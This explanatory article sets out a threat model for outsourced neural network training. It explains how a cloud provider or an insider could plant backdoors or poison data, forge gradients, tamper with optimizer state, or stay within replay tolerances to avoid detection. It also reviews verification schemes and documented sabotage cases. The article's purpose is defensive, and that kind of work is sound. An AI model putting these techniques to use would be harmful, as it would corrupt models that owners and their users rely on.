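# Malicious cloud providers and corrupted gradient updates: a threat model for outsourced neural network training

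## Outsourced training and one step of it

Outsourced training means training a neural network on another organisation's computers. A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those weights. Training needs expensive chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), so many organisations rent them or pay someone else to train the network.

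Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort claim letters into "pay", "query" and "refuse". It downloads a model whose weights are public, collects 20,000 old letters with the decisions its staff made, and sends both to a cloud company for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The cloud company sends back a file of new weights. The insurer tests the model on 1,000 letters it had held back, finds that it agrees with staff decisions about as often as hoped, and starts using it. The insurer knows what training it ordered and how the model scored, but it is trusting the cloud company to have produced the weights as ordered.

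The insurer is the *owner*, the party that specifies the training job and will rely on the model. The cloud company is the *provider*, whose machines run the training. A *verifier* checks the provider's work and can be the owner, a third party or protected hardware. This run had no verifier, although the insurer tested the model.

Verifying a run requires a fixed description of the run the owner wanted. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, has the owner publish the starting weights, the dataset, the training rules (including the loss function, batch size and stopping rule) and smaller details such as the random seeds, data order and numerical precision. Together these make up the *declared procedure*, which leaves the provider no choices about the content of any step. An order such as "fine-tune on these letters, three passes" is much weaker,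 because many different runs would satisfy it and a verifier could not tell which one to expect.

### One training step

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant, which changes the weights a little at a time. Each change is a *training step*. The account below follows *GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), which describes a system for protecting outsourced training.

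Each step begins by selecting a batch, a small random sample of the training examples. With 20,000 letters and batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 625 steps and three passes take 1,875. The random number generator that selects the batches produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so anyone who has the seed can work out which letters were used in step 1,204.

Next, in the forward pass, the network makes predictions for the batch, and a loss function turns the gap between those predictions and the correct answers into one number, the loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass.

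Many training programs clip the gradient before they use it. Clipping forces each number into a narrow range or, in another common version, shrinks the whole gradient when its overall length passes a limit. Engineers introduced it to stop occasional huge gradients from wrecking a run. Finally the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights, applies the update. For plain SGD the rule is

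W(t+1) = W(t) − a·g(t)

where W(t) stands for the weights before the step, g(t) for the gradient and a for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far the weights move.

A model with a single weight illustrates the rule. Suppose the model predicts w times x, the weight w is 1.0, and the batch holds two examples, x = 1 with correct answer 2 and x = 2 with correct answer 3. The predictions are 1 and 2, each too low by 1, so the loss (the average squared error) is 1. The gradient for each example is twice the error (prediction minus correct answer) times x, which gives −2 and −4, or −3 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1.0 − 0.1 × (−3) = 1.3. The predictions become 1.3 and 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.325. If the program had clipped gradients to the range from −1 to 1, it would have used −1 instead of −3, and the new weight would have been only 1.1.

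A *forged gradient* is a gradient the attacker reports that the declared procedure would not have produced. If the provider wants to move the weight from 1.0 to −4, it solves the update rule for the gradient it needs, which is (1.0 − (−4)) / 0.1 = 50. It reports 50, the optimizer subtracts 5, and the weight becomes −4. The same calculation works for every weight at once in a network of any size, so under plain SGD without clipping, one forged gradient can replace the entire model. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues describe an attacker doing this at the last update. With clipping to the range from −1 to 1, the forged 50 is reduced to 1 and the weight moves to 0.9, so reaching −4 would take fifty forged steps. These calculations apply only where someone other than the attacker does the clipping and the update. In an ordinary job, the provider does both and can overwrite the weights directly.

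Few large jobs use plain SGD. A common addition is momentum, where the optimizer follows a running total of past gradients. The optimizer stores this total as a second number, v, for each weight. At each step it computes v(t+1) = b·v(t) + g(t) and then W(t+1) = W(t) − a·v(t+1), with b typically near 0.9. In the example, v starts at zero, so the first step is unchanged. After it, v is −3 and the weight is 1.3. If the same batch came up again, the gradient at 1.3 would be −1.5. Plain SGD would move the weight to 1.45, while momentum would compute v = 0.9 × (−3) − 1.5 = −4.2 and move it to 1.72.

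Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so the size of a move depends on how the current gradient compares with recent ones. On the first step, these two quantities are almost equal in size, so the weight moves by about the learning rate however large the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of −3 and a gradient of −300 both move a weight from 1.0 to about 1.1.

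These stored numbers are the optimizer state, which carries over from each step to the next. Resuming a run from the middle therefore requires the state as well as the weights, and Su and colleagues have the provider keep both. Because the state carries over, one forged gradient also affects later steps. With b at 0.9, its contribution to the state shrinks by a tenth after one step, and about a third of it remains after ten, even if the provider computes those ten steps honestly. A verifier who checked only the later steps, starting from the state the provider handed over, would find nothing wrong.

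### Integrity and the terms that go with it

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, which can be an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a privacy compromise. For outsourced training, availability means the owner gets its model on time. Confidentiality, which NIST includes under privacy, means the provider does not learn or leak the data or the weights. Integrity means the provider carried out the training run the owner declared. One of these properties can matter when another does not. For example, a developer who trains a traffic-sign recogniser on public photographs has no secret to protect, but a tampered model could still endanger drivers.

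NIST defines an integrity violation as making the finished system misperform in a way that serves the adversary. Training needs a wider definition, because a provider that drops part of every batch to save electricity has broken the declared procedure even if no prediction changes. Su and colleagues list both saving computation and planting malicious behaviour among the reasons a provider might cheat.

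A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The insurer's model might sort letters correctly but answer "pay" whenever one contains a certain odd phrase. Some authors use "trojan" to mean much the same thing.

*Data poisoning* means changing training examples or labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is one way to plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker can add the same odd phrase to a few hundred letters and label them "pay", so that the model learns to link the phrase to that label. A provider also controls the program that reads the data and can plant a backdoor there, so proving that the dataset was clean does not rule one out.

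A *hash* is a short string that a standard program computes from a file of any size. Altering a single weight in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same hash. A *commitment* is a published hash of a value, which prevents the publisher from changing the value later without detection. For long runs, Su and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights and optimizer state) into one. The provider can later reveal a single checkpoint and prove that it belonged to the set. A commitment does not show that a checkpoint is correct, because a provider can just as easily commit to a corrupted one.

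*Replay* means running a recorded part of the training again and comparing the results. The two results rarely match to the last digit, because computers round after each operation and different chips add numbers in different orders. For example, with rounding to four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,001. A verifier must therefore accept some difference, called the *tolerance*, as honest numerical error. A *corrupted step* is one whose result differs from that of the declared procedure by more than honest numerical error.

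A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. Intel's version, SGX, sets aside memory that the rest of the machine cannot read in unencrypted form or alter without detection, provided the hardware's isolation holds. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code it is running. In Asvadishirehjini and colleagues' design, the owner waits for this statement before sending the key to its encrypted data. If the run passes every check, the TEE signs a hash of the final model.

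### Where the problem was first posed

Poisoning attacks predate the outsourcing problem. The first known one, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled some of the training data but not the training program. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) removed this restriction because people were already outsourcing the whole training process. They noted that just before a major conference deadline that year, the price of one 16-GPU Amazon machine had reached 144 dollars an hour, the maximum possible.

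Gu and colleagues use a set-up close to the insurer's. A user specifies the network and the training data, and a trainer returns the weights. The user accepts them if accuracy on held-out examples reaches a target, which might come from a service agreement or from a simpler model trained in-house. The trainer never sees the held-out examples but can otherwise do anything, such as add poisoned examples, change the learning rate or batch size, or set the weights by hand. The attack succeeds if the model passes the test and misbehaves on inputs that carry the trigger. For example, their street-sign detector read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. NIST credits this work as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned data, and their argument did not depend on what the trainer did inside any one step.

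*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), the preprint of the system published two years later as GINN, made the single training step the target of attack and defence. It splits each step between a TEE and a fast but untrusted GPU on the provider's machine. The TEE picks the batch, clips the gradient and applies the update, while the GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns a gradient. The attacker controls the GPU and may return a false gradient. The TEE recomputes a random selection of steps to catch this, and clipping limits what the attacker gains from unchecked steps. The backdoor experiments used small image classifiers, which are very different from modern language models, but the threat of a false gradient from a machine the owner cannot inspect does not depend on the network's size.

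### Who outsources training now

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all of them except Meta rent part of it out. For December 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. Those figures include research and serving customers as well as training, so they indicate how much the two developers depend on providers, not the size of any training run. Some providers also compete with their tenants. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and so, more recently, does SpaceX, which has its own AI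 developer. Developers of this size presumably run their own training software on the rented machines, so the provider does less than in the insurer's case but still has possession of the hardware.

Smaller owners can buy training by the step. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released a service called Tinker in October 2025 (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The owner writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and holds the data and the loss function. The program calls `forward_backward` to have the company's machines compute the gradients, and `optim_step` to have them update the model (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*). The update uses Adam, according to the reference page *TrainingClient* (Thinking Machines). The owner can save the optimizer state and download the finished weights. Baseten sells a service with the same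 two calls.

In this setup, the owner chooses the batch for each training step and the provider does the rest. Tinker fine-tunes models, some with more than a trillion weights, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The company behind Tinker promises that its machines will be "doing the exact computation you specified", but an owner with no GPUs has no easy way to check that.

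A single product can involve several companies. Cursor, which makes programming tools, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the result had gone into that base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through a platform that Fireworks AI hosts for running models and for reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by labelled examples). At least part of Cursor's training therefore probably ran on a platform that neither Cursor nor Moonshot operated.

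## Deciding who the attacker is

The insurer cannot tell whether a check on its model's training is good enough until it decides which attacker it is worried about. At the cloud company, managers who watch costs, administrators with passwords to every machine, and outsiders who break into the network could all corrupt a training run, but in different ways. Suppose a verifier recomputed a random 1% of the 1,875 training steps. It would almost certainly catch a manager who skipped half the steps to save money, but about 97% of the time it would miss an administrator who altered only three.

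### Six questions about an attacker

A threat model starts with what the attacker controls. Someone with an ordinary user account can edit a training script and the files it reads. An administrator can also change the operating system, and the provider itself can replace the chips. A protection that works against one of these attackers can fail against a more powerful one, so "the attacker controls the machine" is too vague a basis for designing a defense.

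The provider has to know the declared procedure to follow it, but it does not need to see the owner's test set. The insurer kept its 1,000 held-back letters on its own premises, so the provider could not tune the model to those specific letters. The verifier's rule is harder to keep secret, especially from a provider that serves many customers, so it is safer to assume that the attacker has read it.

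The provider's ability to cheat undetected also depends on when it learns which steps the verifier will replay. If it learns before committing to its checkpoints that the verifier will replay steps 300 and 1,204, it can run those two honestly and corrupt others. If it learns only afterwards, it has to choose which steps to corrupt without knowing which will be checked.

An attacker who knows the verifier's rule may also adapt to it. If the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01 in each number of the gradient, a careless attacker who changes a number by 0.5 is caught, while a careful one stays within the limit by making changes of 0.009 over many steps. Testing a defence against the careless attacker shows very little about how well it would work against the careful one.

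How much an attacker has to change depends on its aim. A provider that wants to halve its electricity bill has to skip about half the computation, while one that wants the model to answer "pay" to one odd phrase might need to alter far fewer training steps. A saboteur who only wants a project to fail does not need to make precise changes.

The last question is what the attacker would lose if caught. If a provider saves 500 dollars by cheating but would lose a contract worth 50,000 dollars if detected, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 1%. That chance would hardly deter someone in another country using a stolen password.

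### Five attackers

The table gives typical answers for five attackers.

| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Must commit | Adapts to the check | Wants | Loses if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider saving computation | Everything on its machines | The whole job, probably the checking rule | When it hands over the training record | Only while adapting costs less than it saves | Payment for work it did not do | The fee, the customer, any deposit |
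| Provider planting a backdoor | Everything on its machines | The same, plus the trigger | When it hands over the training record | Yes, and will spend money on it | A working trigger in a model that passes its tests | The same, and perhaps a prosecution |
| Rogue employee of the provider | Whatever the person's account reaches | Internal tools, and often how colleagues look for faults | Before the provider hands over the record | Yes, if close to the investigation | Revenge, money or an advantage at work | The job, perhaps liberty; the employer loses the deposit |
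| Outside intruder on the host | One machine or many, up to full control | What the files on those machines reveal | Before the provider hands over the record | If skilled and patient | A backdoor, disruption or free computing | Access, and often nothing else |
| One participant among many | Its own data and gradients | The shared weights and rules | Each time it sends a gradient | Yes | A backdoor, or a worse model for everyone | Its place in the group |

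The two dishonest providers have the same machines and knowledge, but they leave different traces. One saves computation by doing less work than it charges for, while the other plants a backdoor and can do all the work it charges for and a little more. An electricity reading that matches the bill therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

When the attacker is an employee or an intruder, the provider is also a victim, and its access logs and code reviews help protect the owner. They would not help if the provider itself were dishonest. The last attacker in the table is one of several organisations that compute gradients on their own machines and combine them, so it controls only its own share of each step.

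An owner who cannot tell whether the attacker is the provider, an employee or an intruder can plan for the provider, because it can do anything on its own machines that the other two can. However, this doesn't account for the others' motives. A penalty large enough to keep a company honest may not deter an administrator who is about to resign.

### Known cases of sabotage

In the best-documented case, the attacker was an intern, and the company was both owner and provider. On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed the intern in August. Futurism quoted its statement that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The company added that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. According to International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage*,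 it also denied online claims that he had disrupted a system of more than 8,000 GPUs and cost it millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024) nevertheless stated 10 million dollars of damage as fact in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

ByteDance later said that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, and it sued him for 8 million yuan, or about 1.1 million dollars (TechNode, 2024). A court rejected that claim but ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open on 13 October 2026.

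In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, the intern admitted using GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. He said he had done this about five times over some ten days. He denies interfering with anyone else's experiments.

His former colleagues allege much more. Five of them put their names to a document that dates the sabotage from March to the end of July 2024, according to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. They say that he

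- added noise to the weights of a text encoder that one project used;
- altered the optimizer so that the weights moved towards a higher loss, and doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values;
- replaced the fixed seed for shuffling the data with the current time, so that nobody could repeat a run to find the fault;
- made single machines skip, very rarely, their synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job.

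The colleagues say the team spent May to July chasing intermittent faults, and that the intern took part in the meetings about them. On 30 July, they say, someone happened to notice altered data-loading code on one machine, and the login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owner had used it. 凤凰网 counted three named witnesses, checked their backgrounds and found that two were joint first authors on an affected project. Those two were well placed to know what happened, but their position does not confirm their account. Neither ByteDance nor the intern had answered the new claims when the report appeared.

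If the colleagues are right, one intern disrupted a large project for about four months, even though it ran on the company's own machines and engineers were looking for the cause. A customer renting those machines would have had much less information to work with. The change to the shuffling seed would matter most to a verifier, because it damages the means of checking as well as the training. If only the intern's version is true, he stopped jobs, which is an attack on availability, and corrupted no weights. Neither version includes a backdoor in a model.

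A second case also dates from 2024, but the details came out only in August 2026. An engineer in Beijing used an old password to log in to a cluster that his department had already moved off, and force-deleted another department's files with administrator rights. The company's maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after he had deleted 89 terabytes, including training data and research files for the company's own models, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Prosecutors concluded that he was clearing space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines, while he said he had thought the data was useless. He received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and his appeal failed. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes this as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

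Nobody could have mistaken the result of this open destruction for a finished model. Both men also worked for the company whose training they disrupted, so the cases are evidence that rogue insiders exist, but neither is an example of a provider corrupting a customer's run. A customer without a verifier would struggle to notice such corruption, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that providers are honest.

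### Four published threat models

Researchers who design checks on training have to choose an attacker too. Four of their choices show how far apart the answers can be.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues let GINN's attacker control everything on the host outside the processor package that contains the TEE, including all the software, the unprotected memory and the GPU. They assume the data is clean when honest users supply it, but once training starts, the attacker may insert, change or delete inputs and forge gradients. The attacker is not allowed to block the service altogether.

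In OVIG, Su and colleagues consider a provider that knows the whole task and the checking rules before it starts. It controls the hardware, the low-level GPU code and the data, and it can submit checkpoints that do not match the run it performed. After training, the provider must commit to its evidence before a random draw decides which intervals a committee of verifiers will replay. The scheme requires a majority of that committee to be honest and assumes that the provider is economically rational, meaning that it picks the most profitable option after accounting for the possible loss of a deposit.

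In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the verifier is a different customer, a reader who wants to know whether a model's author trained it on the stated data. A program called the prover runs alongside the training and writes a signed record of every step. The trainer is malicious and may collude with the prover, so the scheme relies on a small sealed component inside the prover that the trainer supposedly cannot forge, copy or modify. The verifier treats an abandoned run as a failure, because a cheating trainer could otherwise restart until the random checks missed the corrupted steps.

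The attacker in *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) is merely lazy. It wants to charge for training it did not do, but must get past a verifier in a TEE on the same machine. One of its tricks is to run a few passes through the data and invent the results of the rest. Suppose a customer pays for ten passes but the provider runs only three, and one weight is 0.10 after the first, 0.14 after the second and 0.18 after the third. The attacker draws seven more values at random from a normal distribution with the mean (0.14) and standard deviation (0.04) of those three. It does the same for every other weight. Another trick is to copy weights from a model trained for a different task.

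| | GINN, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues | OVIG, Su and colleagues | Witnesses, Liu and Sharma | VeriTrain, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | All software, unprotected memory and GPU; not the processor package | Hardware, GPU code, data and evidence | Script, data pipeline, memory and storage, with a user's rights | The training and the weights it reports; not the TEE |
| Knows | Network, learning algorithm and inputs | The full task and the checking rules | The training run and the published summary of the weights | The network's structure and weights from earlier training |
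| Must commit | At each step, when it reports a gradient | After training, before the random draw | At each step, before the random draw | After training, with the weights from every pass |
| Adapts to the check | Cannot guess which steps the TEE will recompute | Yes; one tested attacker stays within the tolerance | Yes; one test optimises against the published summary | Yes; invents weights that look plausible |
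| Wants | A backdoor | Savings or altered behaviour | A valid certificate for a false claim | Savings |
| Loses if detected | The TEE's signature on the model | Payment and deposit | The certificate | A favourable report to the customer |

VeriTrain leaves out the most attackers because it focuses on providers that want to save on computation. A provider that plants a backdoor can still run every pass it charged for, so the weights it reports come from real training. A saboteur inside the company isn't trying to save electricity. Even among ways to save, Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the number of passes, so their main test doesn't cover others, such as computing at lower precision.

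Witnesses assumes a trainer with a user's rights. That fits an employee with an ordinary account, but a provider has administrator rights and owns the hardware. The sealed component in the fast version is a deliberately scrambled program, and its security against someone who controls the operating system is an engineering assumption. The formal proof relies on something stronger, such as a system that produces a mathematical proof of its own execution. Liu and Sharma also let an author keep the update rule private, provided that every step follows the same one. An insurer that outsources training would have to supply the rule itself, because the provider could otherwise declare a bad rule and follow it at every step.

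OVIG comes closest to the insurer's position, since its provider knows the rules and adapts to them. Its weak point is the assumption that the provider is economically rational. Su and colleagues set the deposit to outweigh, among other things, the provider's private benefit from cheating, but nobody knows what a backdoor in a claims model is worth to a fraud ring. The deposit also belongs to the company, so a rogue administrator or an intruder has nothing at stake. The company still has a good reason to watch its staff and secure its machines, and replaying a corrupted interval can expose the corruption whatever the culprit's motive. But the argument that a few audits are enough because cheating is unprofitable does not hold for these attackers. An owner who fears them should judge the audits by how likely they are to catch the corruption, regardless of the deposit.

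GINN's threat model does not depend on the attacker's motive. The attacker can be a company, an employee or an intruder, as long as nobody breaks into the processor package, which the provider owns. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues rule out attacks that block the service, which excludes the Beijing deletion and everything that the ByteDance intern has admitted. Most of what the intern's colleagues allege would fall within the threat model if it had happened on a rented host.

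GINN and OVIG both miss some attackers. If someone at the insurer had relabelled a few hundred letters before the upload, an honest provider would train on them and every check would pass. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state. Neither system stops a provider from reading the data. GINN gives the GPU an unencrypted copy of the training set, and OVIG has the owner publish it, so the insurer could not use either as designed without exposing its customers' letters. All four models have a single trainer, so none describes one dishonest participant among many.

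## Listing what the attacker can change in a training step

Any attacker has to change something between the starting weights and the file the owner receives. The table lists where it can do so, in roughly the order a training program reaches each place. The owner can use the table as a checklist by writing down who or what carries out each check in the last column. If a check isn't carried out, the attacker can freely change the corresponding part of the training step.

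| Part | Possible change | Effect | What to fix or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Begin from a copy that already contains a backdoor | The backdoor may survive even if every step is honest | Publish a hash of the starting weights and compare the first checkpoint with it |
| Batch contents | Swap, relabel or leave out examples as the program reads them | The model learns from data the owner never supplied | Commit to the dataset and rebuild each batch from it |
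| Batch order | Present the same examples in a chosen order | Can steer the model without altering any example | Fix the shuffling rule and its seed before training |
| Random seeds | Try many seeds and keep the run that suits the attacker | Every step of the chosen run passes replay | Let the owner set the seeds, or draw them from a public source |
| Numerical precision | Compute with fewer digits than declared | Saves time, and small updates can vanish | Declare the precision of each operation and replay at that precision |
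| Forward pass | Alter values inside the network | Gives a wrong loss and a wrong gradient | Repeat the pass from the committed weights and batch |
| Loss | Count some mistakes more heavily than others | The model learns a different task | Fix the loss code and recompute the loss |
| Gradient | Report a forged or outdated gradient | Anything from a small nudge to a new model | Recompute the gradient |
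| Clipping | Skip it or raise the limit | Removes the cap on a forged gradient | Repeat the clipping, or do it outside the attacker's reach |
| Learning rate | Raise or lower it for chosen steps | Some batches count for more than others | Fix the schedule and repeat the update |
| Optimizer state | Overwrite the running averages | Distorts later steps that are otherwise honest | Commit to the state with the weights and check both |
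| Stored checkpoint | Save weights that the run did not produce | The record describes a run that never happened | Require the commitment before choosing what to replay |
| Final file | Replace the model after the last step | The owner receives a different model | Compare the delivered file with the last committed checkpoint |

### What a gradient check leaves open

A verifier who starts from the right weights, rebuilds the batch and repeats the forward and backward passes can catch changes to the examples, the loss or the gradient, but would miss changes made after the gradient is computed. Under plain SGD, doubling the learning rate moves the weights exactly as far as doubling the gradient, yet every recorded gradient would be correct. The ByteDance intern's former colleagues accuse him of something similar. The verifier therefore also has to compute the new weights and compare them with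 the recorded ones.

Some layers also hold numbers that gradients don't update. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, rescales the values passing through a layer. During training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch, and it keeps running averages of both for the finished model to use. An attacker could change the finished model's behaviour by altering these averages, without affecting any gradient. GINN (Asvadishirehjini et al.) saves the batch mean and standard deviation, along with the gradients, for the steps it verifies.

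Owners need to pay attention to seeds because seeds control more than the choice of batch. Many networks use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model does not rely on a few connections. GINN's TEE issues one seed for selecting the batch and others for the random operations in each layer, so the attacker cannot choose them. If the provider chose the seeds, it could train the insurer's model honestly with ten different ones and deliver the version that approved the most claims from a certain repair shop, and replaying that run would not reveal any errors.

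In some training jobs, the randomness protects privacy. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives the trainer a reason to cheat. It might weaken or reuse the noise, skip the clipping, or protect only some steps while claiming to protect them all. An accuracy test would not expose any of this, and the model might even score better.

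The start and end of the run need separate checks. Su and colleagues compare the first committed checkpoint with the model the owner published, and the last one with the model the provider returned. They also require every weight outside the trained set to be the same at the end as at the start. This matters for methods such as LoRA, where a provider could train the small added set correctly and then plant a backdoor in the original weights, which the replayed steps don't update. None of these comparisons detects a backdoor that was already in the public model when the insurer downloaded it.

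### Why one unrestricted step is enough

The forged gradient of 50 in the earlier example follows from a general formula. Let W* be the value the attacker wants a weight to have after the step. Under plain SGD the next weight is W(t) − a·g, so the attacker sets this equal to W* and solves for g:

W* = W(t) − a·g

g = (W(t) − W*) / a

Putting this g into the update rule gives W(t) − (W(t) − W*) = W*. Suppose the weight is 0.30, the target is −0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1. The forged gradient is then (0.30 + 0.20) / 0.1 = 5.0. The optimizer multiplies it by 0.1 and subtracts the resulting 0.50 from the weight, which gives −0.20.

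The derivation puts no condition on W*, and it uses only the current weights and the learning rate, both of which are on the provider's machine. The attacker can therefore train a backdoored copy of the model separately, report honest gradients until the last step of the owner's run, and then report the gradient that turns the honest model into the backdoored copy.

The target need not contain a backdoor. Ge and colleagues describe a trainer that keeps two models, one that follows the private procedure and one trained without the noise. It then uses forged gradients to pull the private model towards the more accurate one. Their design clips gradients, so the trainer has to spread this over many steps. (How far clipping protects the owner is a question for the choice of audit rate.)

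Momentum barely hinders the attacker. The optimizer now subtracts a·(b·v(t) + g), so the attacker removes the part that the running total will contribute:

g = (W(t) − W*) / a − b·v(t)

If v is 2.0 and b is 0.9, the forged gradient in the example becomes 5.0 − 1.8 = 3.2. The new running total is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0, and the updated weight is again −0.20.

Adam is different because it divides an average of recent gradients by a measure of their size. With its usual settings, the average of the gradients includes a tenth of each new gradient, and the average of the squares includes a thousandth of the new square. If, late in a long run, a forged gradient is so large that the earlier ones hardly matter, the first average is about 0.1 times the forged gradient, and the square root of the second is about 0.032 times it. Their ratio is about 3.2 whether the forged gradient is a thousand or a billion.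 With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight moves by about 0.0003, far short of the 0.50 that the attacker needs. Adam was not designed to limit forged gradients, and it does so only if the attacker has not altered the stored averages.

### Tampering with the optimizer state

Suppose the gradient for one weight has been steady at 0.01, so Adam's average of the gradients is 0.01 and its average of the squared gradients is 0.0001. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, which is also 0.01, so each step moves the weight by the learning rate. Now the attacker replaces the average of the gradients with 55.6 and changes nothing else. At the next step Adam keeps nine tenths of the false value, about 50, and divides it by 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight moves by 0.50, from 0.30 to −0.20. The gradient at that step was still the correct 0.01, so clipping it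 would have made no difference.

Tampering with Adam's average of squared gradients has a less abrupt but longer-lasting effect. If the attacker divides that average by 10,000 and the gradient stays at 0.01, the next step is about 30 times too large. A hundred steps later, the steps are still about three times too large, even if the provider has computed everything honestly since the change. Adam drops only a thousandth of this average at each step, so half of any change remains after about 690 steps, which is more than a third of the insurer's run. For momentum, half remains after about seven steps. Many large language-model runs use a faster decay for the average of squares, which shortens the effect.

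An experiment on honest training shows that the optimizer's state can matter even when the usual measurements look the same. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi (2026) trained tiny networks to reconstruct two signals by two different routes, with settings chosen so that both routes ended with nearly equal reconstruction scores. When both groups then received the same new training with their inherited Adam state, they responded very differently over the next ten updates. Swapping only Adam's averages of the squared gradients between the groups, with the weights held fixed, reversed the difference, while swapping the averages of the gradients hardly changed it. The gap had almost closed by 500 updates, so this is evidence that the effect outlasts a single step but not that it is permanent. The networks had internal codes of only two numbers, so the size of the effect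 in a language model is unknown.

Su and colleagues exclude direct attacks on the optimizer state, but their procedure can detect some of them because the verifiers compare the state in each committed checkpoint with the one from their own replay. Neighbouring intervals share a checkpoint, so a provider cannot finish one interval with correct running averages and begin the next with altered ones. However, they test no attacks that alter the state, and their check against the declared starting point covers only the weights. An owner who uses Adam should also require the averages to start at zero, or at the declared values if the job resumes an earlier run.

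The tolerance for the state also needs care. In the example above, dividing the average of the squares by 10,000 changed it from 0.0001 to 0.00000001. A verifier who accepted absolute differences of up to 0.001 in every stored number would have missed this change. A relative tolerance works better for this average because Adam divides by its square root.

### Deviations that save work

A provider trying to save money only wants to do less computing and has no target weights. Su and colleagues try three shortcuts.

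The provider can drop part of a batch. Training programs often split a batch into micro-batches that fit in a GPU's memory, compute a gradient for each and average the results. In Su and colleagues' test, the declared batch has ten micro-batches and the provider uses nine, which saves about a tenth of the computation for the forward and backward passes. If the provider drops one at random, the average is only about 5% noisier, and the finished model would probably score much the same. The provider can do more harm by choosing which one to drop. For example, always leaving out the micro-batch with the most letters about flood damage would save money and also train the model on fewer of those letters.

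The provider can also reuse an old gradient. This saves the forward and backward passes for that step, so doing it on every second step would skip nearly half the computation. The loss can keep falling because weights usually change little from one step to the next, and an old gradient often still points in a useful direction. But the current batch has no influence on the model, and an earlier batch counts twice.

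The third shortcut is to compute in a 16-bit number format, which is faster, and store the result in the declared 32-bit format. The stored file doesn't reveal this. The harm depends on where the provider uses the shorter format. In FP16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.30 are about 0.00024 apart. If the provider keeps the weights themselves in FP16, an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 0.30 is lost to rounding, and the weight never changes, however many such updates follow. Many honest programs use 16-bit arithmetic for the passes but keep a 32-bit copy of the weights to avoid this problem. A declared procedure therefore has to state the format of each operation and each stored value, because "mixed precision" is too vague.

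OVIG's check rejected all three shortcuts in the intervals tested. Without such a check, the owner would rely on a test score that these shortcuts may barely change.

### Honest hardware faults

Silent data corruption happens when a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. A verifier who replays the training step on a working chip gets a result that differs from the recorded one, just as with a forged gradient. The verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone whether an attacker or a defective GPU caused it.

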